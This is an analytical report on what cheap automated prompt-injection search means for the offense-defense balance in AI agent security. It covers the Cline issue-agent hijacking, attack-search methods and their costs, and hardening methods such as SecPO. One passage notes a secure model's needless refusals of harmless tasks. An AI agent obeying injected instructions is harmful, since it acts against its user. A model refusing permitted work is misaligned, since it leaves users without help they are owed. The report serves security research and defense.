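# What Near-Zero Attack Costs Mean for the Offense-Defense Balance in AI Agent Security

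## What does it mean to attack an AI agent, and who pays for what?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send email, open web pages, edit files or run commands, and it chooses its next action based on the text it is given, much of which comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, to make the agent act against its user. A user who tries to talk a model out of its own rules is attempting a jailbreak, which is a different problem. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Newer software writes candidate injections, tries them on an agent and revises them until one works, for well under a cent per try. Whether that gives attackers the advantage depends on what else each side has to pay for.

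### One stream of text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up reference documents and reason about a plan. Then it writes a tool call, which names a tool and the settings to run it with, and the surrounding software executes the call. The result is added as text to everything that came before, and the loop repeats. Unlike an ordinary program, which has separate inputs for separate sources, the agent has one running text, with written markers between the developer's words, the user's words and the tool results.

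In a December 2025 blog post, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the query in a form where the database never treats the user's input as a command. The post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that the model holds privileges and someone without them can get it to use them.

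The markers do exist, though, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these markers. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from that activity, using identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers so that it could learn only the marker's effect. When text written in a user's style carried the tool marker, the classifier mostly identified it as user text and put the probability of the tool role below 20%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but in a related experiment, removing only the imitated style from an injected argument reduced the success rate from 61%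 to 10%.

A model can resist an injection because it detects where the text came from, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on resemblance. If so, an unfamiliar wording has a fair chance of getting through, and automated search is designed to find such wordings. Some models are still harder to fool than others. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) hardened one model by training it to ignore injected instructions, which cut its failures roughly ninefold.

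### The hijacking of Cline's issue agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have celebrated 5 million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added another agent to the project's page on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The new agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, read each "issue", a public note that usually reports a bug, and prepared a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. The issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

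The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that, on a copy of the project, the agent obeyed instructions in an issue title in every trial and installed code the tester had chosen. The rest of the attack route used ordinary software. The issue-reading job shared a store of reusable files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, which held the credentials for publishing Cline to its users.

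Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026 and followed up on January 8, January 18 and February 7, but received no substantive reply. Khan published the findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes, according to its *Postmortem* (2026).

By then someone had already used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from January 28 from public archives. Its title copied Khan's test text, which was in a public repository. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it, changed its title to something innocuous, and kept opening and closing test issues for three more days. Khan had been unsure whether the intruder got in through the issue agent, but the recovered issue makes that by far the most likely route.

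Cline then replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On February 10 an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which answered that it had revoked everything. On February 17 someone used the still-valid npm credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The unauthorized version stayed up for about eight hours, and Likhith (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, put the downloads at roughly 4,000.

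The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low because the added program was harmless and Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. Bargury thinks the rating is absurd. The same credential could have delivered malware, and the outcome was mild only because the intruder, probably a bug hunter making a point, chose a harmless program.

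### Attempts, scenarios and success rates

An attempt is one run of the target agent on one candidate injection. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user wants a summary of an inbox, and the attacker wants a password-reset email forwarded. Benchmarks count each scenario as broken or not. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injection based on how the target responded to earlier attempts.

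The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. Some researchers instead report the attack resistance rate at k, which is the share the attacker fails to break. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the resistance rate at 150 attempts. It also mentions a simpler adaptive attacker that succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries to the defending model, which is an ASR@25 of 7.5%, or a resistance rate of 92.5%.

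The number of attempts, k, matters a great deal. Suppose an agent ignores 99 injections in 100, so each attempt on a scenario has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The agent is nearly safe against a single attempt, but the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through. That chance is less than 10% with 10 attempts and about 95% with 300.

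A 1% success rate is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. However, contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which many real attackers can't.

The 63% figure needs a caveat because some scenarios are easier to break than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, gives each case its own hidden probability of success, and the same approach suits agents. If half of all scenarios break 2% of the time and the other half never break, the average is still 1% per attempt, but ASR@100 is only 43% and can't exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker makes. Adaptive attempts also aren't independent. The chance of success may rise as the attacker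 learns, or stop rising if the search keeps returning to the same bad idea.

### Two ledgers

A working injection is one purchase among several. The table sets out what each side pays for, with the Cline case as the example.

| Who pays | For what | In the Cline case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Search: finding an injection that works | Almost nothing; the attacker copied Khan's test |
| Attacker | Delivery: getting the text in front of the agent | A GitHub account and an issue |
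| Attacker | Avoiding detection | Closing and retitling the issue within minutes |
| Attacker | Turning access into money | No sign that the attacker tried |
| Defender | Hardening the model | A matter for the model's maker, not for Cline |
| Defender | Overhead: checks that slow or limit every use | Maintainers had to approve production releases |
| Defender | Testing | Khan, an outsider, did it |
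| Defender | Triage: checking, ranking and routing reported flaws | Khan's report waited 39 days |
| Defender | Repair | Removing the jobs, replacing credentials twice, auditing past releases |
| Defender | Losses | Eight hours of unauthorized installs, and some trust |

The entries scale differently as the number of attacks grows. Hardening is mostly done once. Chen and colleagues hardened a small model in 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Overhead recurs with every use, including legitimate ones, and Wang and colleagues measured defenses that took up to three times the computation of an unprotected agent. Triage takes human attention, which doesn't get cheaper when computing does. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models that take seconds to produce plausible but false security reports, which experts then spend hours or days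 reviewing.

Of the attacker's costs, automation has cut the cost of search the most. Chen and colleagues say that 800 attempts on each of 80 scenarios cost less than $200 even if every attempt fails, which is under a third of a cent per attempt. "Near-zero" refers to this marginal cost, the cost of one more attempt once the search software is running. The full cost per break is higher because it is all the search spending, including failed searches, divided by the number of scenarios broken. A completed crime costs even more, since the attacker still has to deliver the text, stay unnoticed and get something of value out.

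Even the marginal price depends on the attacker being able to practice in private. Khan could, because Cline's setup was public, including the agent's prompt and the name of the model. An attacker can't copy a company's internal agent this way, so they have to guess at the setup or practice on the live system, where failures leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. Chen and colleagues let their attacker know the user's request and the surrounding data, and acknowledge that this favors the attacker.

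### What "balance" means

The offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as a ratio of costs: what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, against what the defender has spent on its own. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, generalize this to other kinds of attack, including attacks with uncertain outcomes. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the success the attacker can then expect. Choose a level of success, S*. Their measure is

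D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

or, in words, the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker can spend and still expect that much success. A higher number means an easier attack. If a company spends $100,000 protecting an agent and an attacker needs $1,000 for an even chance of breaking it, the ratio is 100. If the company doubles its spending and the attacker now needs $20,000, the ratio drops to 10. So the balance can shift with the amount spent, and for agents the practical question is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of attacker spending.

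Garfinkel and Dafoe also insist that a balance holds only for a particular objective and particular actors. The claim that "AI agents favor the attacker" is therefore too vague to be true or false. We can, however, work out whether a stranger can make an issue-reading agent run code for less than it costs to prevent it.

Arguments about cheap attacks often fail to distinguish who pays less per attempt, who pays less in total, and who loses more. In the Cline case, the attacker paid almost nothing per attempt, while Cline paid for the model because each hostile issue triggered a run on its account. Cline probably also spent far more than the attacker in total, mostly on staff time. But what a defender spends after neglecting a problem is a poor guide to what defense has to cost. Cline needed to spend very little, since Khan's main recommendation was to remove the agent's ability to run commands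 and edit files, which requires changing only a few settings.

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the value of the target as well as the cost of the attack. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of security and technology, examined Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment machinery. Her summary, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017), concludes that the attack probably cost the United States and Israel much more than it cost Iran, mostly in skilled labor, and delayed the program by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at far more than either had spent, so the attackers could still think the operation worthwhile. Conversely, breaking an AI agent that guards nothing anyone wants may not be worth the trouble, even if it costs only a few cents.

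## What does it cost to find a working attack?

Finding a working injection can cost less than 50 cents or more than $1,000. The cost varies partly because some models resist injections far better than others. Much of the remaining variation comes from how costs are counted, since published figures often leave out failed searches.

### The search loop

Almost all automated attacks on agents run the same loop. An attacker model writes an injection, which is placed in something the target agent reads while working on its user's task. A judge, usually another language model, scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal, and the attacker model uses the score to write its next injection. The methods below are all "black-box", meaning that they run the target and use only its observed behavior, not its internal workings.

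Each turn of the loop requires paying for the attacker model's writing, the target's run and the judge's verdict. In *AutoRISE* (2026), which searches for jailbreaks rather than injections, judging took 54% to 72% of the spending because three models read every exchange. Cheaper judging can be less accurate. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that a simple test for a telltale word had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. A vote among three models, each polled three times, made no mistakes on the same outputs. Agent benchmarks partly avoid the problem because a program can check whether the agent made the harmful tool call.

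Methods differ in what they keep from one scenario to the next. A search without training keeps nothing, so all the money goes to attempts. With reinforcement learning, much of the money is spent up front on thousands of practice runs. Each success adjusts the attacker model to write more text like the text that worked, and after training it needs only a few attempts per scenario. A strategy library also takes practice, but it stores the lessons as written notes and leaves the attacker model unchanged. The practice is shorter than with reinforcement learning, and other attacker models can use the notes. But each attempt costs more, because the attacker model has to read the notes and reason about them before it writes an attack.

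### The price of a success

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 paper on SecPO gives the most detailed prices for search without training. They used a genetic search, which keeps a pool of promising injections and asks the attacker model for new ones based on the best of them, up to eight at a time. They tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat messages and travel bookings. For each of 80 scenarios, the search stopped at the first success or after 800 attempts.

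One target was Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers attacked an undefended version, a version hardened with an older method called Meta-SecAlign, and a version hardened with their own method. The other two targets were commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which predates the GPT-6 series. The table shows attempts and costs for successful searches only.

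| Target | Scenarios broken, of 80 | Median attempts | Mean attempts | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 (81.3%) | 13 | 26 | $0.43 | $0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 (90.0%) | 29 | 70 | $0.91 | $2.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 63 (78.8%) | 53 | 109 | $2.56 | $5.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (11.3%) | 29 | 164 | $1.44 | $8.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7 (8.8%) | 96 | 227 | $13.20 | $34.90 |

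The search broke Gemini 3.1 Pro on 72 scenarios and GPT-5.5 on 9, but the median successful search took 29 attempts on both models, and the median costs differed by 53 cents. These medians alone make the models look about equally weak because they include only the scenarios that were easy enough to break. On a strong model, those scenarios are a small and unrepresentative group.

### Adding the failed searches

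The full cost per break also includes the cost of failed searches. Chen and colleagues' table doesn't list that cost, so the figures here are estimates, based on the assumptions that a failed search uses all 800 attempts and that each attempt costs the same as in the successful searches.

For GPT-5.5, the nine successful searches averaged 164 attempts and $8.64, or about 5.3 cents per attempt. At that price, a failed search costs about $42. The 71 failed searches therefore cost about $2,990, or about 97% of the total, and the nine successful ones about $78. The total of roughly $3,070 works out to about $340 for each working attack found, some 240 times the median in the table.

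In general, if p is the share of scenarios broken, C the mean cost of a successful search and N its mean number of attempts, then

full cost per break ≈ C + ((1 − p) / p) × 800 × (C / N)

| Target | Cost per attempt | One failed search | Estimated full cost per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 cents | $31 | $6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 3.4 cents | $27 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 5.4 cents | $43 | $18 |
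| GPT-5.5 | 5.3 cents | $42 | $340 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 15.4 cents | $123 | $1,300 |

The median cost gap between a weak and a strong target is roughly fifteenfold. It grows to more than two hundredfold mainly because of the factor (1 − p) / p, which is 0.11 for Gemini and about 10 for the SecPO model.

These estimates are rough, especially the SecPO one, which rests on seven breaks. Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2% for that success rate, which translates to a range of about $600 to $3,300. The assumption about failed searches could also be wrong in either direction. The search discards repeated proposals, so it sometimes makes fewer than 800 attempts. On the other hand, an attempt on the SecPO model cost more than four times as much as one on the undefended version. The two targets are the same size, so the extra money probably went on the attacker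 model, which may write and reason more when its attacks fail. If so, failed searches cost more per attempt than successful ones, and the estimates are too low.

The choice of attacker model matters at least as much. To keep their results comparable with earlier research, Chen and colleagues ran these searches with Gemini 2.5 Pro on its most expensive reasoning setting. The version they released costs under a third of a cent per attempt, which is ten to fifty times cheaper. If it broke the SecPO model in the same seven scenarios, the full cost per break would fall from $1,300 to less than $30. That is a large assumption, since a different attacker model will find different injections, and a commercial target would presumably add its own fees. Even so, the dollar figures will quickly become outdated, but the ratios between targets may last longer.

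### Many scenarios, few attempts each

An attacker can give up on a scenario that shows no sign of breaking before reaching 800 attempts. For GPT-5.5, the median success took 29 attempts, so five of the nine successes came within that number. Stopping at 29 attempts in all 80 scenarios, at 5.3 cents per attempt, would have cost about $122, or roughly $25 for each of the five breaks instead of $340.

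The remaining four breaks were very expensive, at around $740 each, because going from 29 attempts to 800 would have cost about $2,950 more. For the SecPO model, the same calculation gives at most about $300 per break for an attacker who stops after 96 attempts, and about $2,700 for each break after that. An attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance, and with so few successes, these figures could easily have been different.

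Stopping early saves attempts because scenarios differ so much in difficulty. If every GPT-5.5 scenario had been equally hard and every attempt independent, five breaks in the first 29 attempts would imply that about 83% of scenarios would break within 800, but only 11% did. Either most scenarios were close to unbreakable for this search, or the search stopped producing new kinds of attack. Either way, further attempts on the same scenario were mostly wasted.

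The cost therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one particular company's agent to hand over one particular file has to pay for many attempts on that agent and may never succeed. An attacker who will accept any inbox can try a few dozen injections on each and move on. That attacker needs a supply of targets, however, and eighty benchmark scenarios are only a stand-in for eighty real victims.

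### Paying for practice in advance

For attackers trained by reinforcement learning, most of the cost comes before the first real attempt. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write injections. Their basic setup used 100 training examples, 15 candidate injections for each and ten passes through the data, or 15,000 runs of the target. For the agent version, they trained on half the scenarios in one of AgentDojo's four domains, or about 280, which at the same settings comes to 42,000 runs.

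The cost of training the attacker depends on the target's fees. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) say in *Agent Against Agent* that 10,000 queries can cost more than $100 for a target like GPT-5, so the 15,000 used in training would cost over $150. The trained attacker then needs only ten attempts per scenario, while one of the untrained searches compared with PISmith could use up to 50. Training therefore saves up to 40 attempts per scenario and recovers its cost after about 375 scenarios, or sooner if the trained attacker also succeeds more often, as it did in these tests, usually by a wide margin.

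Training breaks down when the target is too strong, because the method learns by comparing successful and failed attacks within a group generated for the same scenario. If they all fail, there is nothing to compare. When each attack has a 1% chance of success, a group of 15 contains at least one success about 14% of the time, which is enough to learn from. When each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, only 0.15% of groups contain a success, and an attacker practicing on 100 scenarios would see such a group about once in every seven passes through the data.

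Much the same research group ran into this problem with newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6-Terra, and it never succeeded. They then trained it in stages, first against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then against Luna, then against Terra. This attacker succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios on Luna and 45.0% on Terra within ten attempts per scenario. The results depended on the choice of stages. Skipping Luna left the success rate on Terra at 1.6%, and starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano reduced the rate on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. Each stage has to leave the attacker good enough to succeed occasionally against the next target, and Yin and colleagues recommend checking this before paying for the next stage.

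The finished attacker also worked on six models it had never practiced against, succeeding in 47.3% of scenarios on the newer GPT-6-Luna. An attacker can therefore pay for training once and use the result against many models, but it is unclear how much the training cost. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found no training cost in the *Climbing the Hill* paper, so for *AUTOPI* they ran one stage against a model on their own machines. It took 28,800 target runs and 26 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Three stages would take about 78 GPU-hours and 90,000 runs. The original training used paid models, and at a cent per run the fees would be around $900. This figure is very rough because GPT-5-nano costs much less to run than a large model.

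A strong target may be vulnerable even when searching for an attack on it from scratch is hopeless. Training directly against Terra would have produced no breaks, so the cost per break would have been infinite. With two weaker models as intermediate targets, the one-time cost was probably in the hundreds or low thousands of dollars.

Strategy libraries need far less practice. Wang, Yin and colleagues built one called PIMiner, which attacks a set of scenarios and writes up which approaches worked and where they failed. For each later scenario, it gives the attacker model the three most relevant write-ups. PIMiner practiced on 20 scenarios from each of two benchmarks against four models, with at most ten attempts per scenario on each model, or 1,600 target runs in total. Using the library and ten attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded in 16 of 30 AgentDojo scenarios against GPT-5.1 and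 12 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only one against Claude Opus 4.5.

The advertised price of building the library, about $20, covers only the fees for running the targets. Wang and colleagues estimate another $115 or so for the attacker model, $7 for the model that selects strategies and $5 for the one that writes them up. They leave this $127 out of the headline figure because a flat-rate subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered it. Someone paying by usage would spend nearly $150 in total. Wang and colleagues also compare their $20 with more than $100 for reinforcement learning. That is a fair comparison of target fees, but it omits the other $127 of PIMiner's model usage and the graphics processors needed to train a reinforcement-learning attacker.

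Attacks on chatbots can also be developed once and then reused at little cost. *AutoRISE* reports spending $115.85 over about 15 hours to develop its jailbreak strategies, and then $1 to $3 to try them on each additional model.

### The same budget for every method

Papers report costs in such different units that only a side-by-side test can compare the methods. Damianakis and Psounis compared their own system, AutoPI, with AutoDojo, PIMiner and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*. AutoPI and AutoDojo search for attacks without training. Each method targeted Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on up to 949 AgentDojo scenarios. To measure cost, they counted the text that all the models generated, converted it to processor time at a fixed rate and added a share of any training.

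By that measure, one attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI, 2.9 with AutoDojo and at least 4.7 with the *Climbing the Hill* attacker. PIMiner took 14.5, mainly because its attacker model writes about ten thousand tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

A method that uses little compute per attempt may still use a lot per successful attack, however, and AutoPI needs many more attempts. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also gave each method roughly the same total compute, about 51 GPU-hours, and counted the scenarios it broke. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their figures, dividing GPU-hours by scenarios broken. AutoDojo is missing because it skips AgentDojo's largest domain.

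| Method | GPU-seconds per attempt | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken | GPU-minutes per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, refining one stock injection | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| *Climbing the Hill* attacker | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% | 3.8 |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% | 5.6 |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% | 7.5 |

The 24-fold difference in cost per attempt shrinks to about twofold per break. AutoPI has both the best and the worst result. The worst comes from its second mode, which scores low because it is designed to find many different kinds of attack rather than many breaks. The trained attacker's result depends on spreading its 78 GPU-hours of training over about 99,000 attempts. If all of that training were charged to this one test, it would have used up the whole budget before the first attempt. For a single campaign against a weak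 target, there seems to be no reason to train an attacker.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost per break in all four results is between 12 and 25 cents, including failed attempts. That is far below the $7 estimated above for undefended Qwen3.6-27B, mostly because these experiments used only modest open models rather than an expensive attacker model.

Against a strong target, however, no method had a meaningful price advantage, because none found many working attacks. Damianakis and Psounis also attacked Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 97 scenarios. The benchmark's stock injection broke four at the first attempt. AutoPI's broad search then ran the target about 44,500 times and broke two more. Even at one cent per run, that is over $200 for each additional scenario. The trained attacker and PIMiner each broke five in total.

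### What laboratory prices leave out

All of these searches ran under conditions that few real attackers have. AutoPI's attacker model was given the user's request, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, and after each attempt it also received the agent's tool calls and replies, along with the benchmark's result showing whether the attack had worked. A stranger who emails an injection to a company's assistant may get no feedback, which leaves the search with nothing to improve on. The failed training runs against GPT-5.6 show how much this matters, because without any successes to learn from, the attacks did not improve over thousands of attempts.

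An attacker can avoid this by practicing on a copy, but only if the agent's setup is public, as Cline's was. Wang, Yin and colleagues note that several popular coding agents are open source.

Attackers in a benchmark can fail without being banned, but outside the laboratory, as Damianakis and Psounis put it, "every failed attempt is a chance to be caught". Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. An attacker would then have about a 75% chance of making 29 failed attempts without triggering it, but only about 1 chance in 3,000 of making 800. Even weak monitoring would therefore rule out the long searches that produced the last few breaks on GPT-5.5. It would hardly affect someone who makes a few attempts on each of many targets, unless those targets warn one another.

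The model used to write the attacks can also be an obstacle. Chen and colleagues report that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help construct attacks, while Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still do. In one of AutoPI's tests, the open model writing the injections returned nothing usable on 24% of its attempts at a new technique because it declined some of the goals. So far, such refusals look like more of a nuisance than a barrier. The prices also exclude the time of the people who built the software, although much of that software is now free to download.

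Some laboratory estimates overstate what a real attack would cost. Researchers usually search for a new attack in each scenario because they want to measure the method, but a criminal can reuse one that has already worked. The stock injection that broke four scenarios on Haiku 5.5 also broke about 10% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B without any search.

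## How far does training a model to resist raise the attacker's price?

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, changed how researchers judge defenses against prompt injection. Earlier studies had mostly tested defenses against attacks written in advance. Nasr and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks in response to each defense, and success rates against most of twelve published defenses rose from near zero to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Chen and colleagues reprint some of the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model failed in 100% of scenarios with no added defense, 94% with PromptGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for attacks, and 99% with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart.

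Some models have since become much harder to break. The same kind of search succeeded in 86% of scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but in only 11.3% on GPT-5.5. Part of that difference may come from the settings, because GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.5 used a medium amount. Newer models aren't always safer, though, since the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks written by people also succeed much less often than they used to. When testers replay attacks from a public competition, less than 1% work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

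AI companies mostly keep their hardening methods to themselves, so the most detailed account of how hardening works comes from an academic method, SecPO.

### Why earlier hardening fell short

Hardening usually starts with pairs of answers. Each training example contains a user's request, some data and an instruction planted in the data. The good answer does what the user asked, and the bad answer does what the planted instruction asked. Meta-SecAlign, the strongest open defense before SecPO, trains on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to make a model favor one answer over another. Training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

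−log σ( β log [π(good | injected) / π₀(good | injected)] − β log [π(bad | injected) / π₀(bad | injected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a particular answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the original, undefended model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

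DPO normally protects a model's general abilities by discouraging it from drifting too far from the original model. But in this formula, the original model is given the injected text, and on such text it tends to follow the attacker's instructions. Part of the training therefore pulls the model back toward the behavior that the rest is meant to remove.

Chen and colleagues started from what an ideal model would do. Given injected text, it would answer as if the injection weren't there. Given clean text, it would answer exactly as the original model does. It follows that the ideal answer to injected text is the original model's answer to the clean version. Nobody has the ideal model, but the researchers plant the injections themselves, so they have the clean version of every example. SecPO changes only what the original model reads:

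−log σ( β log [π(good | injected) / π₀(good | clean)] − β log [π(bad | injected) / π₀(bad | clean)] )

SecPO holds the model to a much higher standard than DPO does, because it compares the model with the original when nobody is attacking it rather than with the original under attack.

The difference matters most late in training. On each example, the training step is proportional to σ(−m), where m is everything inside the σ above. Suppose an injection shifts the original model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities) by 50 toward the bad answer, and training has so far shifted them back by 50. The model now handles the injected text about as well as the original handled clean text. Under DPO, m is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the step is less than 1% of its maximum and the model learns almost nothing more from this example. Under SecPO, m is 0, so the step is still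 50% of its maximum. When Chen and colleagues trained a model both ways on the same data, DPO reduced the log-probability of bad answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

### The best of 240 attempts

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was that its training attacks came from fixed templates. SecPO instead uses adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and then trains it on those attacks. For each of 19,157 examples, eight parallel searches each try 30 versions of the injection, for a total of 240 attempts. A judge model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 by how far the target went toward obeying the injection. The highest-scoring injection goes into the training set, even if it didn't fully work. Because each search targets the latest version of the model, the attacks adapt as the model improves.

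Chen and colleagues ran this process on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and saved the attacks. They then trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on them without searching for new ones. On AgentDojo, attacks broke 8.8% of scenarios within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% under Meta-SecAlign. On DTaP, a harder benchmark with 1,838 prewritten attacks, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate only from 50.8% to 45.9%, while SecPO reduced it to 7.6%.

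A third benchmark, SEP, tests simple instruction-following and separates the effect of the new loss from the effect of the stronger attacks. The table shows the share of 1,024 cases in which an attack succeeded within 800 attempts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, template attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| DPO, searched attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| SecPO, searched attacks | 12.3% | 13.3% |

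With the old loss, training on the searched attacks improved Qwen's security much less than Llama's, perhaps because the attacks were tailored to Llama. With the new loss, the two models ended up almost equally secure. Training a model on attacks found against another model can therefore work nearly as well as training it on attacks found against itself, but that seems to depend on the training method.

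The hardened Qwen model remained about as useful as the original. It averaged 89.1% on six general benchmarks, compared with 88.9% for the original, and completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89.7%. Other secure models do lose some usefulness. Only 2.2% of the DTaP attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, but it completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks on another benchmark, AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues found that needless refusals accounted for much of Opus's shortfall.

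The training examples contained no agent tasks or images, but the protection carried over to both. An attack that writes instructions onto images failed in all 1,600 attempts per case against the hardened Qwen model. Against the Meta-SecAlign version, it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the goal.

The attacks that still work tend to resemble social engineering, presenting the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which text is untrusted, and they tested Qwen with its reasoning turned off.

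### The defender's bill

Hardening the small model took 288 GPU-hours, and the larger one took 56. Assuming these GPUs rent for $2 to $4 an hour, the first run cost about $600 to $1,200 and the second about $100 to $200.

The search for training attacks probably cost far more than the processors. It made about 4.6 million attempts (240 for each of 19,157 examples), and nearly all of them required paid calls to one Gemini model to write the attack and another to judge it. At a third of a cent per attempt, roughly the rate for the researchers' cheapest attack software, the search would cost around $15,000. The real figure could easily be half or double that, because the models and the length of the texts differ. Training the larger model added no search cost because it reused the attacks.

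Training with Meta-SecAlign raised the estimated full cost per break on Qwen to roughly seventy times its level without the training. The defender pays for the training once, while every attacker who uses this kind of search faces the higher cost.

Other developers can now start from the released attack set. Chen and colleagues used it in place of the usual data for a different hardening method, SecOPD, and the share of DTaP attacks that succeeded fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. Publishing a hardened model lets attackers practice on it in private, with full access to its internal workings, but two attacks that exploit such access succeeded only 5.8% and 10.6% of the time against the hardened Llama model.

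### How much depends on the attacker

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defender. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 study from Google DeepMind, measured how much the attacker matters, using a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 injections, so the swarm can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts, and each team starts with a strategy that worked on an older Gemini model.

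Unlike in AgentDojo, the attacker's goal in the 100 scenarios is a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user is booking a tutor. A model can pass AgentDojo by recognizing that an action is dangerous, even if it would otherwise obey planted instructions. This doesn't work when the action is harmless, so these tests are probably harder to pass. They still matter for security because an attacker may be able to combine several innocent-looking steps to cause harm.

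The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
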